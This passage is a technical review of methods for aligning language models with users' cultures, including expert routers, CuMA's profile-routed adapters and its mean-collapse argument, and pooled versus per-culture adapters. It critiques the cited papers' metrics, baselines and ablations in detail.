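Here $\bar t$ is the average of the topic vectors, $u$ is the user's vector, and the two constants set their relative importance. The router picks the experts whose vectors are closest to $z$, up to five in the experiments. Suppose the topic vector is (1, 0), the user's is (0, 1) and both have equal weight, so $z$ is (0.5, 0.5). Adding up the coordinate differences puts an expert at (0.6, 0.4) at a distance of 0.2 and an expert at (0, 1) at a distance of 1. The router ranks the first expert higher, even though the second matches the user exactly. If no expert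 is close enough, the router groups the experts into clusters and uses the cluster nearest to the user.

The chosen experts reply, and a final step merges their replies into an answer of up to about 200 words. The paper's text calls this step a "composer", while its diagram assigns it to the planner. When asked whether being a housewife can be as fulfilling as a career, the system consulted experts for the United States, India, Japan, China and the Philippines. It answered that both can be fulfilling and included a clause on each country, which is closer to a survey of national views than to a reply adapted to one user.

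### A score that never consults people

The main result is a rise in "cultural alignment" from 0.208 for a baseline to 0.820, over 100 simulated users. This score is the share of experts' replies whose country appears on the planner's list of relevant regions, so it measures whether the router is consistent with the planner. The baseline had no team of national experts and therefore had little chance of scoring well. Nobody compared the answers with survey responses or showed them to people from the countries concerned.

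The scores average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.386, the largest possible for 100 scores between 0 and 1 with that average. This can happen only if 82 runs scored 1 and 18 scored 0, so the measure was all or nothing and couldn't distinguish a good choice of experts from a passable one. Another measure, the share of sensitive topics that the replies cover, averages 1.077, although a share can't exceed 1.

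The test therefore shows that the system usually activates several national experts and that they match the planner's list. It provides no evidence that the answers fit anyone's values better. Each answer took an average of 44.9 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 5.8 seconds for the baseline.

### What each arbiter is told to do

OG-MAR's judge has to choose one option. Its prompt, as published in January 2026, tells it to prefer the answer with the most explicit and consistent reasoning, and to use the vote count only when the arguments are about equally strong. After that, it may consider whose background is most relevant to the question. The abstract describes a judge that takes demographic closeness into account, but the prompt doesn't include the target person's profile. In the marriage example, the judge could see that one agent was Chinese and another Brazilian, but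 not that the person in question was Chinese.

Rewarding consistency is a strange way to predict opinions. Libovický found that a model's survey answers were already more consistent with one another than people's are, and an agent that argues consistently may well represent an unusual person.

The composer in *Whispers of Many Shores* aims instead to write a short, fluent and culturally appropriate text that draws on several experts. This aim makes the composer better suited to showing a range of views, but also more likely to smooth over disagreements. The meta-agent in *Cultural Palette* is more like OG-MAR's judge because it picks one answer, but it is given the country the answer is for.

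None of the three is told to preserve how opinions are divided. OG-MAR could do so most easily because it already counts votes. In the marriage example, it could report that three of the five agents chose children and two chose care in old age. Five people are too few to estimate a population's opinions, but a larger sample from one country, weighted to match its population, would give a distribution to compare directly with the survey.

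## CuMA: adapters chosen by who is asking

*CuMA*, which Ao Sun and six colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, puts its experts inside one network, so it needs only one generation per answer. OG-MAR needs six and Cultural Palette needs seven, because each of their experts has to generate text as input for another model. CuMA's network contains eight adapters, and a router activates two of them for each token, depending on the text and a description of the user.

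Sun and colleagues also argue mathematically that cultures need separate weights. They claim that a model with one shared set of weights drifts towards an average that fits nobody, which they call mean collapse. If the argument holds for language models, joint fine-tuning can't work well, however good the data is.

### Picking two adapters out of eight

CuMA uses Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B as its base model and keeps the weights frozen. It first turns the user's profile into a phrase, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A small embedding model, also frozen, then converts the phrase into a vector $e_d$ of 1,024 numbers. Similar descriptions get similar vectors, so the researchers hope the system can serve people whose exact profile was not in the training data.

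Inside each layer, every token has a vector $h$ that represents the text up to that point. The router joins $h$ and $e_d$ end to end and computes one score per adapter:

$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus e_d]$$

It keeps the two highest scores and discards the other six. Softmax turns the two survivors into weights $g_i$ that add up to 1, and the layer adds the weighted output of those two adapters to its ordinary output:

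$$h' = W_0h + \sum_{i=1}^{8} g_i\,B_iA_ih$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix, $B_iA_i$ is adapter $i$, and $g_i$ is zero for the six adapters left out. If the two best scores are 2 and 1, the corresponding values of $g_i$ are about 0.73 and 0.27.

In the first formula, the text and the profile contribute separately to the score, so switching from a Thai profile to a Dutch one would shift the scores by the same amount whether the question was about religion or traffic. The paper's appendix describes the router as a small two-layer network, which can learn to give a profile more weight for some questions than for others. The researchers presumably used that network and simplified the formula.

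A router trained this way can fall into a rut. Two adapters that happen to do well early get most of the tokens, improve further and leave the rest untrained. To prevent this, CuMA adds a load-balancing term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{lb} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

$N$ is the number of adapters, $f_i$ is the share of tokens for which the router selects adapter $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes this as the usual term for mixtures of adapters. With eight adapters in equal use, each $f_i$ is 0.25 and each $P_i$ is 0.125, so the term equals 2. If the router always picks the same two adapters with equal probability, the term equals 8. CuMA multiplies the term by 0.01, so it only weakly encourages even use.

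Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. For survey questions, the router and adapters learn to predict the letter of the option a respondent chose, and training ends there. For open-ended conversation, a second stage uses either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes eight replies to the same prompt, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

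### The argument for mean collapse

Sun and colleagues start from what they call cultural sparsity, where the gap between two groups' centres is far larger than the spread of views within each group. The model then has to fit both groups with one bell curve (Gaussian).

The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose two equally large groups hold views centred on −3 and +3, each with a variance of 1. The curve has a mean $\mu$ and has to minimise the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people do give. For a curve of any fixed width, this comes down to minimising the average of $(y-\mu)^2$ over everyone's views $y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

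$$\mu^* = \mathbb{E}[y] = \tfrac12(-3) + \tfrac12(3) = 0$$

Almost nobody is at 0, where the density of the real population is 0.0044, about 2 per cent of the 0.1995 at the centre of either group. The paper's general formula for this ratio is $2\exp(-\delta^2/8)$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the groups. The ratio is 0.022 when $\delta = 6$ and shrinks very quickly as the groups move apart.

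The curve also becomes too wide. Its best-fitting variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, or 1 + 9 = 10. So the fitted model is vague, and its most likely answer is one that hardly anyone would give. Sun and colleagues call this the "diluted middle". A router that sends each group to its own expert avoids this problem, because each expert can then fit a mean of −3 or +3 with a variance of 1.

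### Does the proof apply to language models?

The mathematics is correct for a model that can produce only one peak and has no information about who is answering, but a language model has neither limitation.

A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question its own probability. If half a population answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, the model can put half its probability on each end. Minimising cross-entropy pushes the model towards that distribution, not towards 5, even without a profile of the person answering. But without a profile, the model can't tell which half a given person belongs to.

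The profile solves that without separate experts, because the collapse in this example comes from the missing profile rather than the shared weight. Let the profile $d$ be −1 for the first group and +1 for the second, and let a model with a single weight predict $y = wd$. With $w = 3$ it predicts both groups' centres exactly. Both groups pull the weight toward 3 during training, because each group's average error is smallest there. Without the profile, the model has to predict the same number for everyone, so the groups pull that number in opposite directions and cancel out at 0.

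A real model has billions of weights, and some of them may well get conflicting signals from different cultures even when the profile is in the prompt. The proof doesn't cover this, so it has to be tested by experiment. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes a dense model that fits neither assumption. The model has a single LoRA adapter, takes a description of a group as input and learns to output that group's whole distribution of answers, using the same forward Kullback–Leibler loss as the proof.

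It is also doubtful that survey data meet the condition of cultural sparsity. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) chose the question on the importance of God because it divided their countries more than any other question they considered. The average answer was 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, with standard deviations of about 3.4 and 2.5. The squared gap is only about 1.7 times the average variance within a country, compared with 36 times in the example with groups at −3 and +3. This comparison is only an indication, because cultural sparsity is defined on the model's internal vectors, not the survey's scale. Neither country's answers look much like a bell curve either, since 39 per cent of Americans chose 10 and 52 per cent of Chinese respondents chose 1.

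Something like averaging happens when the training data leaves out who gave each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference training then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer reply A to B and B to C, while 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points and B averages 1.4. Training would favour B, although most raters prefer A. This is a good reason to record who the raters are, but any model that can take this information as input benefits from it.

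Whether mean collapse can explain CuMA's results therefore depends on whether the dense baselines received the person's demographic profile. The paper gives one prompt template for each dataset, not for each method, and the survey template begins with the person's age, gender, country, education, marital status, religion, ethnicity and employment. The fine-tuned baselines very likely received the same profile as CuMA. If so, the comparison is fair, but the proof doesn't describe the baselines. If they didn't receive it, the proof comes closer to describing them, but the comparison is unfair because CuMA had information they lacked. The paper's notation doesn't settle the question, because the main text writes the dense model as depending on the prompt alone, while the appendix adds the profile.

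### Results on the World Values Survey

For the survey test, Sun and colleagues took 500,000 examples from WorldValuesBench and used about one in eleven for testing. The dense baselines are full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains a single adapter. MixLoRA and HydraLoRA each have several adapters and a router whose only input is the text's internal vectors. HydraLoRA's adapters share their $A$ matrix and differ in $B$. The distances are earth mover's distances, so lower is better.

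| Method | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama distance | Qwen accuracy (%) | Qwen distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 32.42 | 0.397 | 31.68 | 0.385 |
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 37.06 | 0.311 | 34.92 | 0.286 |
| LoRA | 34.30 | 0.254 | 40.06 | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25 | 0.221 | 45.54 | 0.223 |
| MixLoRA | 45.20 | 0.244 | 43.50 | 0.290 |
| HydraLoRA | 46.50 | 0.235 | 45.36 | 0.279 |
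| CuMA, small adapters (rank 8) | 48.90 | 0.190 | 49.02 | 0.198 |
| CuMA (rank 64) | 50.46 | 0.187 | 50.64 | 0.188 |

CuMA leads full fine-tuning by about five points of accuracy on both base models. With some 45,000 test examples, that gap is too large to be due to chance in which examples were tested. The lead is smaller in macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally (32.50 to 30.50 on Llama and 31.50 to 28.21 on Qwen). On Llama, the small version of CuMA only ties with full fine-tuning on this measure. Some of CuMA's accuracy advantage therefore seems to come from predicting common answers better, and a system meant to protect minority views should be judged at least as much on rare ones.

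The results give little evidence about performance on new questions, because the training and test data contain the same 239 questions. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models had somewhat more trouble with unseen questions than with unseen countries.

The LoRA result is suspiciously poor. On Llama, an adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of survey answers was less accurate than the untrained model with a profile in its prompt. The adapter has as much capacity as the small version of CuMA, whose eight adapters of rank 8 hold as many weights as one of rank 64. Either routing adds almost 15 points or the LoRA baseline was badly trained.

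One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. The CuMA paper gives one rate for each base model, and the rate for Llama, where LoRA did worst, is a quarter of the rate for Qwen. Both are low for adapters. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with nine supposed improvements, including DoRA, another of CuMA's baselines. Once the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, all ten reached peak scores within 1 to 2 per cent of one another, though their best rates could differ tenfold. Of the 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants that Lee, Ko and colleagues checked, fewer than 30 per cent had tuned the rate. Their own tests covered mathematics, code, common sense and following instructions, but not surveys or mixtures of adapters. CuMA's adapters also learned well, apparently at the same low rates,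 so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. Still, I would put little weight on CuMA's lead over LoRA and treat full fine-tuning as the real competitor, although nothing shows that the learning rate for full fine-tuning was tuned either.

The results of a second test, Community Alignment, also have a copying problem. In this test, a model has to predict which of four replies a person preferred. LoRA has an accuracy of 38.53 and a macro-F1 of 30.50 on both Llama and Qwen, and DoRA has 39.20 and 31.50 on both. Two different base models are very unlikely to produce identical pairs of scores for two methods. The full fine-tuning scores do differ between the models, and CuMA beats them by 7.3 points on Llama (52.45 to 45.15) and 7.7 on Qwen (57.20 to 49.50). The people in this dataset come from only five countries: the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy.

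### Is it the profile in the router?

If CuMA performs better because it separates cultures, removing the profile from the router should remove most of its advantage. Sun and colleagues tested this change with Qwen, along with several others.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.64 | 31.50 | 0.188 |
| No profile in the router | 47.08 | 29.98 | 0.197 |
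| No profile in the router, no load balancing | 45.26 | 27.49 | 0.266 |
| No profile in the prompt | 44.26 | 22.99 | 0.306 |
| No routing and no profile in the prompt | 32.15 | 19.25 | 0.352 |

Removing the profile from the router lowers accuracy by 3.56 points, about 70 per cent of CuMA's lead over full fine-tuning. It raises the distance by only 0.009, a quarter of the lead on that measure. This fits the theory poorly, because mean collapse concerns the shape of the distribution and, of the two measures, only the distance captures that.

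The profile has a larger effect in the prompt than in the router. Replacing it in the prompt with a generic instruction lowers the score by 6.38 points and raises the distance by 0.118, even though the router still receives the profile. The paper labels this row "without semantic routing", but the change it describes is to the prompt. So the frozen model and its adapters get much of their information about the user from the profile in the prompt, as an ordinary fine-tuned model would. That profile also changes the vectors $h$ of all later tokens, so a router that receives only $h$, like those in MixLoRA and HydraLoRA, still gets some information about who is asking.

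In Sun and colleagues' tests, dropping the load-balancing term from a text-only router raises the distance from 0.197 to 0.266. This increase is almost eight times the effect of the profile itself, and it brings the distance close to HydraLoRA's 0.279. Uneven use of the adapters may therefore explain more of the large distances of MixLoRA and HydraLoRA than the missing profile does, although Sun and colleagues attribute them to "stereotyping" by routers that use only the text.

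The same problem affects another test, in which every token uses all eight adapters instead of two. Accuracy fell to 48.08 and the distance rose to 0.227, and the researchers conclude that strict separation is essential. But when every adapter is selected, each $f_i$ is 1 and the $P_i$ add up to 1, so the balancing term is always 8 and can't guide training. This version therefore lost its load balancing as well as its separation, and either change could have caused the worse results.

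The last row of the table, the version without profiles, is also odd. It is barely more accurate than the untrained model (31.68), even though a model trained without profiles could still learn the most popular answer to each question. Perhaps the researchers switched parts off in a finished system instead of training a new one without them. If so, the ablations may exaggerate what each part contributes, because a system that has learned to rely on profiles would do worse without them than one that never had them.

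The demographic group asking evidently affects which adapters the router picks for questions about values but hardly affects its choice for arithmetic, as its designers intended. Given the same survey question, different groups shared 18.2 per cent of their active adapters on average, compared with 76.4 per cent for problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Two groups that each picked two of the eight adapters at random would share 25 per cent on average.

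When the researchers plotted the average adapter use of 65 countries, the countries formed clusters resembling the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They take this as a sign that the router learned which cultures have similar values. But the router receives the country and religion through an embedding model that already places related descriptions close together. A plot of the embeddings alone would show how much of this clustering existed before training.

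### Profiles left out of training

The researchers also tested whether CuMA works for people unlike those in its training data. They divided the countries into nine cultural clusters, removed some profiles from each and trained the system on the rest. Accuracy on the removed profiles averaged 48.06 per cent, compared with 50.18 when training included them. The drop was smallest for the English-speaking cluster (1.67 points) and largest for the African-Islamic one (2.36).

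A removed profile was a combination of attributes such as age, gender and education within a country. The system might never have seen a university-educated woman in her fifties in Thailand, but it had seen many other Thais. The small loss therefore shows that CuMA can fill in gaps within countries it has seen. It doesn't show how CuMA would handle a country missing from the survey, although the paper's phrase "zero-shot cross-cultural generalization" might suggest that it does.

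The table for this test also raises a question about the headline distance of 0.188. With full training, the nine clusters have distances from 0.197 (English-speaking) to 0.281 (Central Asia). All are worse than the overall figure, but an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Either the two tests used different people, or the overall figure compares distributions that pool people from several clusters. Pooling can hide errors. If a model makes Egyptians too secular and Swedes too religious by the same amount, their combined distribution can look perfect. A pooled figure would still measure every method the same way, but it would miss the kind of error that a cultural system most needs to avoid.

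### Low entropy is not a match

Sun and colleagues present entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, as a direct check on mean collapse. The dense models' answers had an entropy of about 1.38, and CuMA's had about 1.17. In natural logarithms, these values correspond to an even spread over roughly four options and roughly three. They interpret the lower figure as evidence that CuMA had avoided mean collapse.

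Whether lower entropy is better depends on how divided the people are. Suppose a group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, which gives an entropy of 0.69. A model that answers 60–40 has an entropy of 0.67 and a distance of 0.10 from the group. A model that answers 95–5 has an entropy of 0.20 and a distance of 0.45. Judged by entropy, the second model is better at avoiding an averaged answer, but it gives only 5% probability to an answer that half the group chose.

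A model's answers can fall in the diluted middle and still have very low entropy. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education and rate the importance of God. Bielik gave a 5 about 90 per cent of the time. The survey answers from such men were spread over the whole scale, and 37 per cent of them were 10. The distance between the two distributions was 0.365, about as bad as that of the untrained models in the CuMA test. The theory of mean collapse predicts a vague central answer, not a confident one like Bielik's.

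Whether 1.38 or 1.17 is better depends on the entropy of people's own answers within each group. If that entropy is 1.17, CuMA has the right amount of uncertainty, but if it is 1.5, CuMA is further off than the dense models. CuMA's lower earth mover's distance is some evidence that its extra confidence was justified overall, but the models' entropies add nothing to that evidence.

The researchers counted how many of the two-word sequences in open-ended replies were distinct, and CuMA's replies had the most variety. This rules out the repetitive use of a few stock phrases, but it doesn't show that the variety is related to users' cultures.

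### GPT-4o as teacher and judge

The survey and preference-prediction tests are scored against answers from people, while GPT-4o judged the open-ended writing. It saw a user's profile and two replies, one from the system under test and one from the base model, and chose the reply that suited the user better. The table shows how often it chose each method's reply when the base model was Qwen.

| Method | Community Alignment, DPO | Community Alignment, GRPO | PRISM, DPO | PRISM, GRPO |
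|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 66.8% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 65.2% |
| HydraLoRA | 71.5% | 73.6% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| CuMA | 77.5% | 78.2% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

GPT-4o also supplied the reward in GRPO training, giving 1 for a reply it preferred to the base model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Training therefore optimised almost exactly the test score. A model trained this way can score well by learning GPT-4o's judgement of what a Brazilian wants to hear.

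DPO avoids that loop because its pairs of preferred and rejected replies come from the people in the datasets. CuMA's lead over full fine-tuning is just as large with DPO, at about 11 points on both datasets, so the circular reward can't account for it. The judge is still GPT-4o, however. When the researchers checked it against people's actual choices, it agreed with 83.3 per cent of them on Community Alignment and 89.8 per cent on PRISM.

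Five researchers with backgrounds in sociology and computer science also judged a sample of 100 cases from the GRPO systems, without knowing which system wrote each output.

| Method | Preferred to the base model by the experts | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 59% | 64% |
| MixLoRA | 68% | 71% |
| HydraLoRA | 68% | 72% |
| CuMA | 74% | 78% |

The experts ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o but rated all of them slightly lower. Agreement beyond chance was high, between 0.81 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests the judge is consistent, but CuMA's lead over HydraLoRA is six cases in a hundred, too few to rule out chance. The audit didn't include full fine-tuning, the strongest dense method.

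The experts' instructions also limit the audit. They checked whether a reply reflected the target culture's position on the World Values Survey's dimensions, such as traditional versus secular-rational values, but weren't asked which reply they or the user would like. A reply that urged an Egyptian student to defer to her father could score well for matching the Egyptian average, whatever the student believed. The audit confirms that GPT-4o and the experts recognise the same cultural profile, but only people with those profiles could say whether the replies suited them.

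### Routing by profile elsewhere

CuMA's basic idea has some independent support. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a smaller model that predicts how a particular person will rate a text, such as how toxic they will find a comment. Its router selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater's demographics and a learned vector for that rater. They compared it on five datasets with several other models, including a LoRA-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the demographics in its prompt.

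The routed model did best where raters disagreed a lot and demographics helped to predict their ratings. On the toxicity data it had the lowest error in every demographic group. The Llama model made poor use of the demographics in its prompt, but it did best on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics hardly mattered. These results are better evidence for routing than the mean-collapse proof, because they suggest that a single model may fail to use a profile even when its prompt includes one. Part of the routed model's advantage may come from its vectors for individual raters, since on four of the datasets at least 85 per cent of the raters appeared in both training and test data. But a model that had both rater and demographic vectors, without experts, did worse than the routed model on most of the datasets.

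A profile-based router is limited by how well a profile predicts a user's views. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier in which attributes such as age, gender and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. A deployed system would also have to obtain the profile, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may be incomplete, wrong or unavailable for privacy reasons. Their template includes religion and ethnicity, which many users would not want to tell a chatbot.

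CuMA needs modest computing resources compared with systems of several agents. The small version took 124.5 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 45.5 for LoRA. It then generated text about 21 per cent more slowly than LoRA, but used only 5 per cent more memory.

### Experts for dimensions of culture

CuMA's eight adapters have no fixed meaning, but the router uses profiles, which ties the adapters to groups of people. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead organises its experts by aspects of communication that vary in every culture. One set handles contextuality, or how much of a message's meaning depends on the situation. Another handles interpersonality, or the relationship a speaker takes up towards the listener. The third handles normativity, or what counts as appropriate behaviour.

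CALM looks for cultural cues in the text itself rather than requiring a profile. Some cues are explicit, such as idioms and honorifics, and others are implicit, such as tone and formality. Training pulls together the representations of texts from the same culture and pushes those from different cultures apart. The experts then process the combined cues, and the model writes an answer. It estimates which cultural identity the answer expresses and revises the answer if the estimate doesn't match the original cues.

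This design doesn't assign people to groups, so it can treat two Egyptians differently if they write differently. But it has less information when a user asks a short question in neutral English, while CuMA would still have the user's country.

The published tests don't show which approach represents values better, because CALM's tests mostly measure knowledge and classification. On CultureAtlas, a set of true and false statements about customs, a version of CALM built on the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.1, and GPT-4 had 93.1. On a hate-speech dataset with raters from five English-speaking countries, this version of CALM averaged 83.7 per cent accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 78.2.

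The three dimensions seem to matter within CALM. Putting all the experts in one undivided pool lowered the CultureAtlas score from 89.1 to 82.9. Replacing them with a single shared network lowered it to 83.5, so on this test separate experts without the dimensions did no better than one shared network. The size of the base model mattered even more. CALM scored only 76.8 when built on the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, so the lack of a comparison with a plain 32-billion-weight Qwen3 on CultureAtlas is a serious gap.

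## One pooled model or one adapter per culture

*Cultural Palette* and *CuMA* keep separate weights for different cultures to avoid the blurring of cultural differences expected from a single model. Joint fine-tuning is simpler, because the developer trains, tests and updates one set of weights. The developer also doesn't have to assign each user to a culture, which helps users who may fit more than one, such as someone in Berlin with Turkish parents. A pooled model can still use a country named in the prompt.

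Small groups may also gain from shared data. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a small country agree with a statement, and developers have answers from only 20 of them. Their estimate will typically be off by about 11 points. If a neighbouring country with thousands of answers stands at 65 per cent, borrowing its figure gives an error of only 5 points. The small country's own data becomes more accurate than the borrowed figure at around 100 answers. A pooled model can borrow in this way during training, although borrowing can also make its answers worse, which is interference. A separate adapter has only its own examples and whatever the base model already knows.

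The comparisons in earlier sections can't show which effect is larger. Cultural Palette's joint baseline was a much smaller model than the system it was compared with, and CuMA's single-adapter baselines may have been badly tuned.

### Ten adapters against one

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *CoCoA*, studying which foods, drinks, names and places a model associates with a culture. They worked in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu and four languages of India. Some prompts are "grounded", which means they contain a cultural cue. If a prompt asks for a typical Korean dessert drink, for example, the model should prefer *sikhye*, a sweet rice drink, to espresso. Other prompts are "neutral", such as a sentence about drinking something alone at home, and the model should favour neither drink.

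Each item gets a score $s$, which is its log-probability after the prompt minus its log-probability in the original model without any prompt. The subtraction stops common words from winning just because they are common. The Cultural Bias Score then compares every local item $l_i$ with every Western item $w_j$ and counts how often the Western one scores higher:

$$\text{CBS}=\frac{100}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[s(w_j)>s(l_i)\right]$$

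Two local and two Western drinks give four comparisons. If the Western drink wins one of them, the score is 25. The ideal score is 0 on grounded prompts and 50 on neutral ones. Both scores are necessary because a model that always named Korean drinks would score 0 on both kinds of prompt, which is ideal for grounded prompts but very poor for neutral ones.

Training uses the same pair of items with both kinds of prompt. One part of the loss rewards a higher score for the local item after a grounded prompt. Another penalises any gap between the two items' scores after a neutral prompt, and a third keeps that gap close to its value in the original model. Lee and colleagues first trained one adapter per language, then a single adapter on the pooled data. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the ten languages, on prompts and items that were not in the training data.

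| Version | Grounded prompts (ideal 0) | Neutral prompts (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Ten adapters, default settings | about 15 | 53.5 |
| Ten adapters, adjusted settings | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| One pooled adapter, default settings | 17.2 | 56.2 |

On grounded prompts, the pooled adapter achieved a reduction of 19.2 points, about 91 per cent of the separate adapters' 21.2. When Lee and colleagues instead prompted the original model by telling it that it had the relevant cultural background, its score stayed at 36.2.

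Pooling did worse on neutral prompts. The pooled adapter ended up 6.2 points from balance, almost as far as the original model, but it leaned towards Western items, whereas the original had leaned towards local ones.

Lee and colleagues caution against attributing the whole 5.9-point difference to pooling. For four of the ten languages, they had adjusted the weights of the loss terms because the default values left the neutral score far from 50. For Korean, they raised the weight of the third term from 1 to 20. Without these adjustments, the separate adapters averaged 53.5, so 3.2 points of the difference come from tuning. The other 2.7 points are consistent with interference, but they did not isolate the cause. The standard errors are 1.4 and 1.7, so chance could also account for much of those 2.7 points, although a comparison on matched test sets would be more sensitive than these separate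 errors suggest.

Scores also differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. With default settings, the separate adapters' neutral scores ranged from 33.8 for Vietnamese to 69.1 for Korean. Adjusting the settings lowered Korean to 51.3 but raised Vietnamese only to 36.0. Separate adapters can be tuned for each language, which is an advantage whether or not interference exists. If the pooled adapter had the same rank as the others, the separate adapters also have ten times as many trainable weights in total, so a larger pooled adapter might close some of the gap.

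This test was easy for a pooled adapter, however. Every comparison sets a local item against a Western one, so the adapter has to learn nearly the same rule in all ten languages, which is to move away from the Western item when the prompt contains a local cue. The language of the prompt also helps to identify the culture. Questions about values are harder because the same question may need opposite answers for two countries. The result shows that one adapter can learn when local associations are appropriate, but it has not been tested on keeping Turkish and American views of freedom apart.

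### What does a router recover?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, built CultureManager to avoid interference. For each culture and task, GPT-4o writes web search queries, such as one about how Spanish speakers express hostility on social media. A search agent summarises the pages it finds, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task. The researchers generated about 1,000 examples per culture and trained one LoRA adapter on each culture's set. For each input text, the base model picks the most relevant culture from a list, and the system uses that culture's adapter. If the model answers "Others", the system uses no adapter.

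The main test covers ten content-moderation tasks, two each in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish, including detecting hate speech, threats and spam. In a second test, models judge whether statements about life in China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey are true. Zhang and colleagues also trained simpler models on World Values Survey answers, either unchanged or with many rewordings of each question, a method from *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024). They made separate and pooled versions of each kind of model, which gives four direct comparisons. The table averages their F1 scores over the five cultures in each test.

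| Training data | Test and base model | Separate models | Pooled model | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Moderation, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 39.9 | −3.6 |
| Reworded survey questions | Moderation, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9 | 50.2 | +2.2 |
| Survey answers | True or false, Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 49.8 | +2.6 |
| Reworded survey questions | True or false, Qwen2.5 7B | 53.1 | 54.0 | +0.9 |

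The table does not show a general penalty for pooling. Pooling raised the average in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in one. Culture by culture, the pooled model scored higher in 9 of 20 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Some scores were also very unstable, such as the pooled model's F1 for Arabic hate speech, which had a standard deviation of 14 points over five training runs. Zhang and colleagues note that adding cultures did not always improve performance and take this as confirmation that interference exists. Interference may well have caused the clearest loss, 8.1 points for Turkish moderation after training on plain survey answers.

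CultureManager itself averaged 54.9 on moderation and 60.0 on the true-or-false test, ahead of the best pooled model by 4.8 and 6.0 points. This lead doesn't show that routing helps, because CultureManager was also trained on different data, written for the tasks in the test. More than half of the lead on moderation comes from detecting Chinese spam, a task that seems unlikely to involve a clash of values, where CultureManager scored 63.5 and the pooled model 37.3.

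The direct test of routing trains one model on all of CultureManager's data. Zhang and colleagues plot the results without printing the scores, and describe the loss in performance as larger than the one they found with survey data. They suggest that the variety of task formats made interference worse. That is plausible, but it means the experiment mixed tasks as well as cultures. A model trained to detect both Bengali threats and Chinese spam may do worse because the tasks conflict, even if the two cultures agree about everything.

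The router picked the right culture more than 95 per cent of the time on most tasks but was less accurate on spam. On the moderation tasks, picking the culture mostly means recognising the language. A question in plain English from a user in Lagos or Melbourne would give the router almost no evidence of the user's culture.

The CoCoA results give a rough estimate of how accurate a router needs to be. Lee and colleagues' separate adapters scored 15.2 on grounded prompts because each prompt went to the right adapter. Suppose a router fails on a share $p$ of prompts, and those prompts get no adapter and score 36.4. The average becomes $15.2+21.2p$, which equals the pooled adapter's 17.2 when $p$ is about 0.09. The router has to be right about 91 per cent of the time to match the pooled adapter. At 95 per cent accuracy, the separate adapters keep about half of their lead.

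Sending a prompt to the wrong adapter may be worse than using none. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter for Bielik, the Polish model, on the survey answers of five American demographic groups, leaving out questions about religion. They then asked the model about the importance of God. The distance between its answers and the survey answers fell by an average of 16.8 per cent for the five American groups and rose by 50.2 per cent for Chinese groups, although each prompt stated the person's country. For Slovak groups it fell by 10.4 per cent, probably because Slovaks' average answer to this question is close to Americans'. The damage from a routing error thus depends on which two cultures the router confuses. A developer who looked only at the average over the 58 groups outside the training set would have missed these differences, since the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

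A dedicated adapter can also move a model further from the culture it is meant to represent. When Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Qwen3-4B on five Chinese groups, its distance from those groups grew by 13.9 per cent. These results come from one question and three countries, but they suggest that a culture's own adapter is not always the safe choice.

Adapters may also become less useful as base models improve, though not evenly. With the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, CultureManager scored 67.6 on the Arabic tasks, barely above the 67.2 that Zhang and colleagues got with a cultural prompt. On the Bengali tasks it scored 50.7, while the best other method scored 41.5.

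### Where the idea of interference came from

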